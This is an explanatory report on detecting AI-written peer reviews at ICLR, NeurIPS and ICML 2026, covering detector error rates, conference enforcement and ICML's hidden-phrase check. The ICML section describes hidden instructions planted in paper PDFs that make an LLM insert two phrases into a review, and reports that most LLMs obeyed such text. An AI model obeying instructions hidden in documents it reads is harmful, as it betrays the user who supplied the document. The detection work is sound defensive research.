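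In their table of results, the researchers count a flagged expanded review as a correct detection, because elaborating on notes goes beyond polishing. Calling such a review "fully AI-generated" is still wrong, but by that standard only flagged polished reviews inflate the number of violations.

### How far mixed authorship could lower the figure

The test results allow a rough calculation of how much of the 21% could come from reviews with some human input. Saha and colleagues did not make this calculation, and the shares of polished and expanded reviews in it are assumptions chosen for illustration, since nobody has measured them. The detection rates are theirs. Pangram flagged 98.3% of the reviews with no human input when both kinds of prompt are taken together, 3.1% of carefully polished reviews, 92.6% of expanded reviews and no human ones. This gives

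share flagged = 0.983 × a + 0.031 × p + 0.926 × e

where a is the share of all reviews with no human input, p is the share that reviewers had an LLM polish carefully, and e is the share that an LLM expanded from notes. Reviews that people wrote without AI add nothing.

Suppose 35% of reviews were carefully polished. Errors on them would add 0.031 × 0.35, or about 1.1 percentage points, to the flagged share. The share with no human input would then be

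a = (0.21 − 0.011) / 0.983 ≈ 20%

If LLMs expanded another 10% of reviews from notes, those reviews would account for 9.3 of the 21 percentage points, and *a* would fall to about 11%. For loose polishing, 0.20 replaces 0.031 in the formula. The table gives the results for several combinations.

| Assumed shares of all ICLR reviews | Share with no human input |
|---|---|
| 35% carefully polished | 20% |
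| 35% loosely polished | 14% |
| 35% carefully polished, 10% expanded | 11% |
| 35% loosely polished, 10% expanded | 5% |

Careful polishing can account for only a small part of the 21%. Even if every reviewer who didn't leave the whole job to an LLM had used one for careful polishing, about 19% of reviews would still have had no human input. Reviews that an LLM expanded from notes could account for far more, because Pangram flags nearly all of them as fully AI-generated. At these detection rates, the scan would have produced the same 21% if no reviewer had left the whole job to an LLM and 23% had asked one to write up their notes. That is very unlikely, given how many reviewers had a reason to save time, but the detector's labels alone don't rule it out.

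So the doubt about the 21% concerns reviews that people and LLMs wrote together, not wholly human ones.

Some evidence suggests that LLM use at ICLR often went beyond careful polishing. Pangram put only about 22% of the carefully polished test reviews in its mixed category. At that rate, if all the unflagged ICLR reviews had been carefully polished, about 18% of all reviews would have fallen in the edited categories, but the scan put at least 29% there. Either many reviewers had an LLM do more than fix the wording, or the version of Pangram used for the scan labelled text as edited more readily than the version Saha and colleagues tested.

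The scan may have used a different cut-off for the top category, which would affect the whole calculation. The test reviews were also simulations. An LLM made the notes for the expanded reviews by summarizing finished reviews, so the notes covered everything a real reviewer ended up saying. Real reviewers in a hurry might write three lines and leave the rest to the LLM, and "fully AI-generated" would then be a more accurate label.

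### Comparing a review's points with an AI's

EditLens analyzes only the review. Duarte and colleagues built Sem-Detect, published in May 2026, to compare a review's points with those that LLMs make about the same paper. They expected a human reviewer's more unusual points to remain even if an LLM polished the wording.

Sem-Detect's training data consisted of reviews of 800 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. It included 3,065 human reviews. Four LLMs polished each of these, producing 12,332 "LLM-refined" reviews, and also wrote 6,768 reviews from scratch. The researchers told the LLMs to give the same scores as the human reviewers, because LLMs otherwise tend to be too positive and a detector could learn to treat praise as a sign of AI writing.

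To classify a review, Sem-Detect first has an LLM break it into separate claims. It discards those that merely describe the paper and keeps judgements, suggestions and questions. It then takes three AI reviews of the same paper that give the same score and breaks them up in the same way. An embedding model turns each claim into a vector, as EditLens's training did for whole texts. For every claim cᵢ in the review, Sem-Detect finds the most similar claim c in any of the three AI reviews:

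sᵢ = max cos(cᵢ, c)

The average of sᵢ over all the claims measures how closely the review matches what LLMs wrote about the paper. The median score was about 0.73 for AI reviews and about 0.64 for both human and refined reviews. In one example, a review by the LLM DeepSeek called a paper's proofs rigorous and said its method might not scale to large models. Other LLMs had made both points in nearly the same words. This review averaged 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the human reviews of the same paper.

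Sem-Detect combines this average with four other measures of the claims and four measures of style, such as how predictable the wording is. On a combined score for the three classes, where 1 is perfect, the full detector reached 0.84, compared with 0.76 using style alone and 0.59 using the claims alone. The claim measures are good at separating AI reviews from the rest, but the detector needs the style measures to separate a human review from a polished one, since both make the same points.

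In tests on reviews of known origin, Sem-Detect correctly labelled 91% of AI reviews and 92% of refined ones. It labelled fewer than 3.5% of refined reviews and 0.7% of human reviews as AI. Its most common mistake was labelling human reviews as refined, which it did for 35% of them.

Sem-Detect also missed many more AI reviews when they came from unfamiliar models. When Duarte and colleagues tested it on reviews from three LLMs not used in training, the share of AI reviews it caught fell from 91% to 67%. With unfamiliar prompts as well, the share fell to 65%. False alarms stayed rare because Sem-Detect put most of the doubtful cases in the refined class.

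#### Two answers for the same conference

The table gives the full results of Duarte and colleagues' comparison on ICLR 2026 reviews, which used the labels that Pangram had published.

| Label | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| LLM-refined | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

EditLens's 24% is higher than the 21% it found for the whole conference, perhaps because the researchers had to fit its five categories into three. When Sem-Detect labelled a review as fully human or fully AI, EditLens gave it the same label about 70% of the time.

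We can't check whether either set of labels is correct, because reviewers wrote these texts long after ChatGPT had become common and left no public record of their drafts or prompts. Even if the detectors agreed, both could be making the same mistake. Duarte and colleagues say they did not aim to establish which method is right, and they consider both results plausible.

Sem-Detect's known errors don't explain the gap. If it caught only 65% of AI reviews and raised no false alarms, its 5% would correspond to a true share of about 8%. If the true share were 24%, it would have to have missed about four out of five AI reviews, far more than in any of these tests. ICLR reviewers may have used models and prompts that were harder for it to detect than those three unfamiliar LLMs, but its detection rate would have to drop much further.

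Sem-Detect's known errors do affect the other two rows. It correctly labels only 64% of human reviews, so it would label 34% of all reviews as human if about half actually were. Many of the reviews in its 61% were therefore probably written without an LLM, and that figure shouldn't be quoted as the share of reviewers who had help.

The detectors may also be measuring different things. EditLens would probably classify an expanded review as AI-generated because of its wording, while Sem-Detect might classify it as refined because the main objections are the reviewer's. If ICLR had many such reviews, both detectors could be roughly right. This is arithmetically possible, since under the fairly modest assumptions in the last row of the earlier table, Pangram's 21% falls to 5% when only reviews with no human input are counted. Those assumptions were arbitrary, though, so the match with Sem-Detect's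 figure is not evidence that they are true.

A reviewer whose review is labelled "LLM-refined" may still have broken the rules. In another test, Duarte and colleagues took human reviews of 90 papers and replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the reviewer's judgements, suggestions and questions with an AI's. The share that Sem-Detect labelled as AI rose with each step, but it rose sharply only at three quarters. Sem-Detect would usually not have labelled a review as AI if half its points came from a chatbot. Its 5% figure is therefore closer to the share of reviews in which an LLM supplied nearly all the points than to the share in which it supplied many.

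Saha and colleagues also compared reviews with AI reviews of the same paper, but they judged the approach too unreliable for individual reviews. They generated 45 AI reviews for each paper and trained a classifier on the similarities. It flagged 4.0% to 8.2% of polished reviews, depending on how they measured similarity, and 2% to 4% of human ones.

The two studies' verdicts differ more than their results. Sem-Detect had an error rate of up to 3.5% on polished reviews, while Saha and colleagues found a rate of 3.1% unacceptable in Pangram, although the studies tested different reviews. Duarte and colleagues warn against treating Sem-Detect's label as a definitive judgement, and they expect the method to work less well if LLMs start making more original points.

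### Separating the ideas from the wording

Wording may contain more information about how someone used an LLM than these error rates suggest. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared about 5,000 human texts with 40,000 LLM-generated texts and 273,000 human texts edited by LLMs. The generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones and higher entropy, meaning that they spread their words more evenly. Editing raised the variety only slightly and lowered the entropy. Generation and editing therefore affected entropy in opposite directions, so a detector could in principle learn to tell generated texts from edited ones.

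Simple measures of style separated edited texts from generated ones, but were much less effective at separating edited texts from untouched human writing. Shan and colleagues used encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, research abstracts and Reddit posts, but no peer reviews, so we don't know how well their results apply to ICLR reviews.

Conferences care about whether the reviewer did the thinking, and a detector that ignored the wording altogether would come closer to testing that. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) published such a detector in October, in *IDEALENS*. IdeaLens uses an LLM to reduce a text to an outline. Each item gives the role of a passage, such as "evidence" or "recommendation", and a short description of its content. A classifier then estimates from the outline whether the ideas came from a person or an AI.

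The researchers trained the classifier on outlines of about 842,000 web documents that Pangram had labelled as human or AI. Pangram's labels are based on wording, but an LLM had rewritten all the outlines, which removed most traces of the original wording, so the classifier could match the labels only by learning how human and AI content differ. As a control, the researchers trained the same model on the full texts with the same labels. The project has ties to Pangram. The company provided research credits, and Mohit Iyyer, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the EditLens paper.

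To test whether IdeaLens tracks the source of a text's ideas, Rajendhran and colleagues took 237 human documents and had LLMs write new ones from increasingly detailed descriptions of them. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the results as AI when the LLM received only the topic, and 7% when it received the person's full outline and an instruction to add nothing. Pangram 4, a newer version of the company's detector, flagged 100% of the first group and 92% of the second. An LLM wrote all of these texts, so Pangram's flags were correct about the wording.

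In a test of the reverse case, seventeen people wrote 50 short stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the originals. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these stories and Pangram 4 flagged 8%. With only 50 stories, the 68% figure is uncertain by more than ten points either way, but the difference between the detectors is too large to be chance. A reviewer could similarly delegate their judgement by asking a chatbot for objections and writing them up in their own words. Pangram would usually label that review human, so the 21% leaves out an unknown number of reviews written this way.

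Rajendhran and colleagues then ran both detectors on the reviews from the two earlier studies. Pangram 4 correctly labelled nearly all of the more than 5,600 human reviews, which is further evidence that it rarely mistakes wholly human reviews for AI ones. IdeaLens did almost as well on the human reviews. It also labelled as human 99% of Saha and colleagues' polished reviews and 92% of Sem-Detect's refined reviews, which were produced with a prompt that asked for a rewrite.

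IdeaLens missed many AI reviews. It caught 65% of those LLMs wrote from the basic prompt in Saha and colleagues' data, 71% of those from the elaborate prompt, and 71% of the AI reviews in Sem-Detect's data. Peer reviews may be an especially hard case, because reviewers all fill in the same form, with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, which leaves less room for human and AI content to differ. IdeaLens's verdicts can also be unstable. When the researchers extracted five outlines from each document, the verdict stayed the same for 94% of randomly chosen documents but for only about half of those near the threshold.

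The most useful result for the 21% figure is that IdeaLens scored reviews an LLM had expanded from a person's notes much closer to AI reviews than to polished human reviews. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more likely to contain AI ideas, the expanded reviews averaged 68.5, compared with 77 for AI reviews written from the paper alone and 4 for polished human reviews. The notes contained a human reviewer's main points, and the LLM expanded them to about four times their length. It had the paper and instructions to elaborate, so much of what it added was probably its own content.

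That weakens the defence that an expanded review is just the reviewer's opinion in an LLM's words. The defence is more convincing when the reviewer supplies a detailed outline and forbids additions, since IdeaLens treated most such texts as human. Pangram would flag both kinds of review, so its label doesn't show which kind an ICLR reviewer submitted.

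## How ICLR acted on AI-written reviews

On 19 November 2025, the day after Pangram's post, ICLR announced that it would use detection tools to flag suspicious reviews and rely on area chairs and senior area chairs to confirm which ones were AI-generated or very poor. Reviewers who had posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, would face consequences that could include desk rejection of their own papers. Authors who had received such reviews were to send the chairs a confidential message with evidence. ICLR expected this to take one to two weeks and planned a further post on the rejected papers and the "irresponsible reviewers". It also thanked the community for "running large-scale meta-analyses", which presumably included Pangram's, but it didn't name the company or comment on the 21% figure.

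The retrospective of 31 March 2026 gives the fullest account of what happened next. ICLR ran two detectors on every review and emailed area chairs about the reviews that both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs were to treat the flag as one aspect of a review's quality when they reported low-quality reviews. ICLR compares these emails to its usual alerts about suspiciously short reviews. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly reported for low-quality work would lose their place in the reviewing pool.

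That is a milder penalty than the one ICLR threatened in November, and it applies only to repeat offenders. In the retrospective, ICLR doesn't mention rejecting anyone's paper because of a review they wrote. It also doesn't say how many reviews were flagged by both detectors or confirmed as poor by area chairs, or how many reviewers it removed. ICLR may have punished some reviewers without announcing it, but the public account it promised in November leaves out these details. In a later post about the 2027 submission rules, ICLR promised another post "soon" on reviewers who delegate their work to AI, but it doesn't seem to have published one. ICML did publish figures, including 497 rejected papers, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026).

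ICLR said it was cautious because detectors are "far from perfect" and because it didn't want to penalise reviewers who had used an LLM for the writing but whose judgements were reasonable. In practice, ICLR policed bad reviews, using AI authorship as a clue. An area chair looking for poor quality was unlikely to act against a reviewer who had a chatbot do the whole review if the result was competent. The disclosure rule could have caught such a reviewer, but ICLR doesn't report comparing the flags with what reviewers had disclosed on the form.

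### Requiring two detectors to agree

ICLR did not name its two detectors, so nobody outside can work out how often they were wrong together. Published error rates for two commercial products at least show what the answer depends on. In the tests reported in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Pangram labelled 3.1% of polished reviews as AI and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. If their errors were independent, so that a mistake by one made a mistake by the other no more likely, the share of polished reviews that both would flag is

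0.031 × 0.034 ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%

At the other extreme, GPTZero might be wrong about every review that Pangram is wrong about. Both would then flag 3.1%, and the second detector would have added no protection at all. For cases in between, we can use the correlation *r* between the two detectors' errors:

share flagged by both = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The table applies this to an assumed 25,000 polished reviews, about a third of ICLR's total.

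| How the errors are related | Polished reviews that both flag | Out of 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | 0.1% | 26 |
| Moderately correlated (r = 0.3) | 1.0% | 262 |
| As correlated as possible | 3.1% | 775 |

Two detectors' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. Pangram's error rate on polished reviews varied widely depending on which LLM polished them. If another detector also makes more errors on reviews polished by the same LLMs, the two will often be wrong about the same reviews. Even a moderate correlation gives ten times as many shared errors as independence would, so multiplying the two error rates could badly underestimate how often both detectors are wrong.

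The rule misses few reviews written entirely by AI. Pangram caught 98.3% of the reviews with no human input and GPTZero caught 95.8%, so both must have caught at least 94.1%. But the rule also does little to protect reviewers who had an LLM expand their notes. The two detectors flagged 92.6% and 89.4% of those reviews, so both must have flagged at least 82%. If ICLR's detectors behaved similarly, its area chairs received lists containing few reviews that an LLM had only polished but possibly many that it had expanded from notes, all described as "entirely LLM generated".

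Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that a detector of this kind measures the wrong thing. Most conferences allow a reviewer to write a full assessment and have an LLM correct the English. They prohibit pasting a confidential paper into a consumer chatbot, even if the reviewer then writes every word of the review. A detector will rate the permitted review as more suspicious than the prohibited one. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose that conferences ask whether the evidence fits a permitted way of working better than a prohibited one, and decide in advance what rate of false accusations they will accept.

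They also warn that when violations are rare, even a good detector flags more people who followed the rules than people who broke them. Suppose 1% of 10,000 reviewers broke the rules and the rest polished their reviews with an LLM. A detector that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 3.1% of polished reviews would flag 95 violators and 307 innocent people. Violations were probably much more common at ICLR. If 15% of reviewers had broken the rules, the same detector would flag 1,425 violators and 264 innocent people. Nearly one in six flags would still be wrong, which is far too many for automatic punishment.

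How much this matters depends on what happens after a review is flagged. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia accept that a weakly calibrated detector may be good enough if it is only used to choose which texts someone reads first, which is roughly how ICLR used its detectors. An area chair who finds a flagged review accurate and specific can ignore the flag. But an area chair told that a review is probably AI-generated may read it less charitably, so the human check isn't fully independent of the detector.

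### The leak of reviewers' names

The leak of names from OpenReview disrupted the whole review process eight days into the one to two weeks that ICLR had set aside for this work. According to its timeline, ICLR learned of the bug on the morning of 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. By then someone had collected the details of more than 10,000 submissions, which ICLR puts at 45% of the conference, and was passing them around. The next morning, ICLR found that someone had identified the reviewers of 600 papers in public comments on those papers. People who were neither authors nor reviewers harassed several reviewers and offered them bribes.

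ICLR also heard that people may have known about the bug since 11 November, the day the reviews came out. Any change to a review since then could have resulted from pressure, so ICLR reset the text of the reviews as well as the scores. It considered starting again with new reviewers but decided that the extra work would be unreasonable and would affect other conferences. It replaced the area chairs instead, so anyone trying to influence a decision would no longer know whom to approach. The new area chairs worked in groups of three on difficult cases and had until 6 January to finish.

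This makes it harder to trace how AI-written reviews affected the decisions. Reviewers normally revise their reviews when authors point out mistakes. Some who had posted a chatbot's output may have replaced it with something better after a complaint, and ICLR's reset would have restored the original. ICLR also reassigned papers to different area chairs nine days after asking the first ones to look for poor reviews. It doesn't say when it emailed the detector results, so it's unclear whether they went to the first area chairs or to the ones who made the recommendations.

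Suppose a paper had three human reviews with a score of 4 and an AI review with a score of 8, and was rejected. The new area chair may have discounted the AI review because it was flagged, found it unconvincing, or sided with the majority. The public record contains the scores and the decision but not the flags. So if papers with AI reviews were accepted about as often as others, the AI reviews may have made no difference, or area chairs may have corrected for them. ICLR found that acceptance followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, but that finding covers all reviews together, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

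### Invented references in papers

ICLR was much tougher on papers than on reviews, because it had evidence that anyone could check. It ran LLM detection on all submissions and told area chairs which ones had a high proportion of AI text. But it had said in November that it would act only if a chair found concrete evidence of a violation, such as a false claim. The most common evidence was hallucinated references, which are citations to works that don't exist. Many submissions had at least one.

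To find fabricated references, ICLR used a system that extracted each paper's references and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and through a web search. The system raised many false alarms. For example, if authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English, it might not find the original and would flag the reference. Area chairs checked the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked all of them again by hand. At least three people looked at every paper with a flagged reference. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed case and let its authors appeal. ICLR says this is partly why its desk rejection rate was higher than in earlier years, but it doesn't say how many of the 779 rejections were for references.

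This software may have been less accurate than the detectors ICLR used on reviews, but its mistakes were easy to correct. A chair who doubts a flag can search for the cited paper, and an author can refute the charge by sending a link. A reviewer accused of using an LLM can't disprove it as quickly, and the area chair can't look up the answer. But the method is narrower, because an author who let an LLM write the whole paper but checked the bibliography would pass.

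Researchers also disagree about how serious a single invented reference is. *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, describes a debate about this that followed an independent analysis of NeurIPS 2025. The analysis found at least 53 accepted papers with one or more hallucinated references. The options included retracting such papers and letting authors correct them. An invented reference shows that nobody checked the citation, which is a good reason to distrust the rest of the paper, but it doesn't show that the experiments are wrong. ICLR chose the strict option, but its choice was easier than NeurIPS's because it found its cases before the conference and had no published papers to retract.

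### Rejecting papers on a detector's score

NeurIPS went further in 2026 and rejected papers mainly because of what a detector found in the writing. It did this only in its position paper track, which is for papers that argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The track's chairs required authors to write these papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for minor changes such as copy-editing. They reasoned that AI-generated text is often slick but can drift from what its authors meant, which leaves reviewers to check it. In June, NeurIPS announced that it would desk-reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, and would ask for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule.

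The segments, or windows, that Pangram judges separately in a paper are normally about 250 to 350 words long. At first, 28.2% of the papers had every window flagged, which the chairs found surprisingly high. They ran several checks before acting on it:

- They tested 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, whose papers are similar in style but predate ChatGPT. None had even half its windows flagged.
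- They reran the detector with windows of about 100 words, in case a little AI text was causing it to flag long human passages. The share of papers with at least 90% of their windows flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.
- They had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite passages from ten of the FAccT papers in a dozen ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted kinds of editing, but it did flag the clearly forbidden ones. When the LLM wrote only the last 20% of a passage or less, Pangram never flagged the result.

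The smaller windows made the test more lenient. When the chairs tried them on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, only seven reached 90%. The editing test is limited evidence because it used only ten passages for each kind of editing. Even with no errors in those ten, the true error rate for any one kind could still be as high as about 26%.

The chairs then set different thresholds depending on what else they knew about the authors.

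| Outcome | Windows flagged | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, normally without appeal | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected, normally without appeal | 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this threshold, or had another desk rejection | 79 |
| Rejected, normally without appeal | 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or made no declaration | 22 |
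| Asked for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

One rejected author complained on Reddit, and Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes the resulting debate about circular reasoning, false positives and whether it was fair to rely on a closed-source tool. The circularity objection is strongest for the 22 papers in the third row. Their authors faced a lower threshold if they said they had not used AI, so the chairs treated the detector's score as evidence that they had lied, then used the supposed lie to justify acting on a lower score. An honest author whom the detector had misjudged would have been better off declaring some AI use. The chairs reply that they couldn't rely on declarations alone because so many submissions appeared to break the rule.

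The false positive objection is weaker than Pangram's 3.1% error rate on polished reviews might suggest. Most of the reviews Saha and colleagues tested fit into a single Pangram window, so 3.1% is an error rate per window. NeurIPS rejected a paper only if Pangram flagged at least half of its many windows. If a polished paper had 20 windows, each with an independent 3.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of ten or more false flags would be about 1 in 9 billion. But as Saha and colleagues point out, errors within a paper may not be independent. If an author's style resembles an LLM's, it does so on every page, and Pangram might flag most of the paper. We can't tell from their data how often this happens. The FAccT papers are reassuring about authors who wrote without any AI, but none of those papers had been polished throughout with it.

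The chairs also put the burden of proof on authors. Those who could appeal had until 15 June to provide a version history of their paper and show that the AI had added no new substance. The history had to include one version from before they used AI and one from just after the AI's largest edits. The chairs concede that they often can't distinguish people who use AI heavily but responsibly from people who break the rule, and argue that the research community shouldn't have to do the work of drawing finer distinctions. That is reasonable for future years, when authors will know to keep drafts. It was harder on authors in 2026, because the policy, as the chairs quote it, required them to declare AI use but didn't mention keeping a record.

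A rejection rate of 18.4% was not unusual for this track. In 2025, NeurIPS desk-rejected 140 of the 657 position papers it received, or 21%, under the criteria in its call for papers. The use of AI-detector results as evidence was new. These results suited the track's rule better than they would have suited ICLR's rule for reviews, because a detector of AI writing comes closest to measuring a violation when the rule forbids AI writing. A detector can also check dozens of passages in a paper, but often only one in a review.

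### New rules for ICLR 2027

ICLR expected more submissions for 2027 and set limits in advance. No author could appear on more than 20 papers, and each could appear on only one paper that had no author qualified to review. According to its author guidelines, ICLR would desk-reject excess papers at random until everyone was within the limits. The chairs wanted to protect reviewers' time, and they note that a quarter of the 2026 papers without a reciprocal reviewer ended in desk rejection. (That would be nearly 1,000 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections in the retrospective, so the two posts probably count from different totals.)

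Despite the limits, submissions roughly tripled from 2026, if Hiemstra's informal figure of 60,000 is right. Hiemstra reported that some people were now arguing for using AI to review papers. Hiemstra called the idea "completely insane" and suggested that conferences could invite their speakers instead.

Reviewers for 2027 may still use AI in a limited way, but under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who has an LLM generate or edit any part of a review must also submit the assessment they originally wrote themselves and their exchanges with the LLM. If they polished the review over several rounds, they must include what they typed in each one. ICLR suggests that they consider skipping the LLM and submitting the original, since ICLR and the authors care much more about a reviewer's unedited thoughts.

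This rule lets a chair compare a review with the reviewer's original draft and check whether the LLM only fixed the English or added new objections. In 2026, EditLens could only estimate from the finished text how far a review had moved from its draft. The rule also covers expanded reviews, which the 2026 policy left unclear. ICLR treats a substantial mismatch between the original assessment and the final review as misrepresentation, so using an LLM to turn three lines of notes into a page of criticism would probably count as a violation.

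This approach depends on reviewers being honest about using an LLM. Someone who wants to hide it can leave the box empty or ask the LLM for a rough-looking draft to put in it. ICLR forbids using AI to write the original assessment and reserves the right to run detectors, but in these cases it has only the same kinds of evidence as before. The possible penalties are heavier than removal from the reviewing pool and include desk rejection of all the reviewer's papers and restrictions on submitting to future conferences.

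Authors must also disclose more. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to have a section on AI use. Authors must report any LLM help with forming hypotheses, designing experiments, writing proofs or interpreting results. ICLR recommends, but does not require, that they report help with drafting or readability. Reviewers face a stricter rule on wording and must declare even a light LLM edit.

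ICLR scheduled the 2027 reviews for release on 29 October 2026 and the decisions for 9 December. It does not show authors the reviewers' original assessments, and says only that senior area chairs and program chairs may use them. Outsiders who repeat Pangram's scan will therefore have only the finished reviews and a detector's classifications of them, as in 2025, unless ICLR publishes the results of its own comparisons.

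## ICML's hidden instructions for catching AI-written reviews

The detectors used on ICLR's reviews analyzed only the finished text. ICML, which collected its 2026 papers in late January, hid instructions in the papers so that an LLM asked to review one would include two particular phrases in its answer. It then searched the reviews for those phrases.

### A choice of two policies

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* why the organisers didn't simply repeat the ban. They surveyed past reviewers in November 2025. Of the 74 who answered the second survey, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred a rule that allowed some LLM use. About half said that, as authors, they would require a ban for reviews of their own papers. The sample was small, but either rule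 alone would probably have put off many reviewers, so ICML adopted both.

Under ICML's conservative policy, reviewers could not use LLMs at any stage, except inadvertently through tools such as web search and spell checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper, find related work and polish their own review. They could upload the paper if the service did not train on it and limited how long it kept the data. They could not ask the LLM to summarize the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review.

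Authors could require the conservative policy for their paper or accept either policy, and reviewers stated a preference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports their choices for ICML's main track.

| Who chose | Conservative | Permissive | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of 23,918 papers | 29.4% | Not offered | 70.6% |
| 16,824 reviewers | 16.2% | 33.9% | 49.9% |

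ICML then told each reviewer which policy to follow on all their papers. If a paper's authors required the conservative policy, all of its reviewers had to be under that policy. Other papers could have reviewers under both policies. Authors who required the conservative policy also had to be willing to review under it. Because so many reviewers accepted either policy, ICML could put 63% of them under the conservative one without overruling anyone who strongly preferred the permissive one.

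ICML therefore describes the people it later punished as having explicitly agreed not to use LLMs. This is true of most of them but perhaps not all. Kim and colleagues mention another 486 reviewers whom area chairs invited during the reviewing period. ICML required them to follow the conservative policy without asking their preference.

The organisers expected the permissive policy to be harder to enforce. Agarwal and colleagues note that a conference that allows polishing can no longer use certain detectors to find violations. This fits the later finding that Pangram labels some polished reviews as AI. The organisers allowed polishing anyway because about 70% of the reviewers surveyed said they were likely to use LLMs for this.

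### Two random phrases in each paper

ICML adapted its check from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Nihar Shah, one of the paper's four authors, was ICML's scientific integrity chair.

The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid text in the paper's PDF instructing any LLM to include both phrases in its review. They then searched the reviews of that paper for the pair, and a person checked every match. ICML says it did this to every paper, while Kim and colleagues mention only papers reviewed under the conservative policy. ICML's version fits the results better, since the check also flagged reviews by people under the permissive policy.

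Rao and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on how people write. They give three reasons why a test based on typical LLM wording can't offer firm guarantees. Such a test could repeatedly flag the same reviewer by mistake if that person habitually uses a phrase that other reviewers rarely use. People's writing also changes, so old reviews are an unreliable standard for new ones. And a conference tests tens of thousands of reviews, so even a small error rate produces some false accusations.

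Drawing the phrases at random avoids the first two problems. A reviewer who doesn't use an LLM or see the hidden text can't know which pair of phrases the organisers drew, so the reviewer's habits can't make a match with that pair likely. The third problem remains, but the organisers can calculate its size.

### The chance of a false match

The number of possible pairs is

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.5 billion

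so the chance of drawing any given pair is about 1 in 14.5 billion. This is the basis for ICML's statement that the probability is smaller than one in ten billion.

A human review could contain more than two phrases from the dictionary by coincidence. If it contains *m* of them, it contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and any of these could be the pair drawn for the paper. The chance of a false match is then

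m(m − 1) / (170,000 × 169,999)

This is about 1 in 520 million for a review with eight dictionary phrases and about 1 in 12 million for one with 50.

The organisers also had to consider the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of wrongly flagging at least one review in the whole collection. This rate can't be higher than the sum of the probabilities for the individual reviews, even if the errors are related, as they might be for reviews of the same paper. In an update on 26 March, ICML put the rate at 1 in 10,000 for the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy.

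ICML doesn't show its calculation, but the figure is easy to reproduce. If every review contained eight dictionary phrases, and therefore 28 pairs, the sum would be

53,000 × 28 / 14.5 billion ≈ 0.0001

With one hidden phrase per paper, the same assumption would give 53,000 × 8 / 170,000, or about 2.5 expected false matches. Requiring both phrases makes that number far smaller.

Emi's 1 in 10,000 for EditLens is a false positive rate per text, so EditLens would wrongly flag about five of 53,000 human-written reviews. ICML's figure means there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of any false match in the whole conference.

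The original method also guards against chance matches. A review that happened to contain every phrase in the dictionary would match any draw, so Rao and colleagues add up the number of dictionary phrases in each review. If the total across all reviews is too high, they set aside some reviews or phrases until the family-wise error rate is below the chosen limit. They do this before looking at which phrases were drawn, because otherwise their choices could bias the result.

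These calculations cover only the chance that a reviewer writes both phrases by coincidence. A reviewer might also notice the hidden text and quote both phrases to warn the area chair, so ICML had people read every flagged review.

### The reviews and papers ICML rejected

The check flagged 795 reviews, written by 506 reviewers under the conservative policy. ICML deleted these reviews. Of these reviewers, 51 had more than half of their reviews flagged, so ICML removed them from the pool and deleted their other reviews too.

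ICML then desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers had written flagged reviews. ICML's first announcement, on 18 March, attributed these rejections to all 506 reviewers. The update corrected the number of reviewers to 398 but left the number of rejected papers unchanged. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration, so ICML removed their reviews but rejected no papers because of them.

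The 795 reviews were 1.5% of those written under the conservative policy, and the 506 reviewers who submitted them were nearly 5% of the roughly 11,000 under that policy. Most of the 506 probably did not paste in an LLM's answer for every paper. They had just under five reviews each on average, and in ICML's tests, most LLMs followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. If a reviewer pasted in an LLM's answers for five papers, and each had an independent 80% chance of containing the phrases, the check would flag at least three of them 94% of the time. But only one in ten of the 506 had more than half of their reviews flagged.

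In the update, ICML also thanks people who had contacted the organisers to admit breaking the rule. ICML doesn't say how many did, but their admissions are separate evidence that the check caught real violations.

### What a match proves, and how much the check missed

A match is strong evidence that someone gave the paper to an LLM and that some of the LLM's output ended up in the review, but it is not evidence that the LLM wrote the whole review or that the review was bad. ICML says it made no judgement about quality or intentions. It didn't need to, because the conservative policy banned any use of an LLM.

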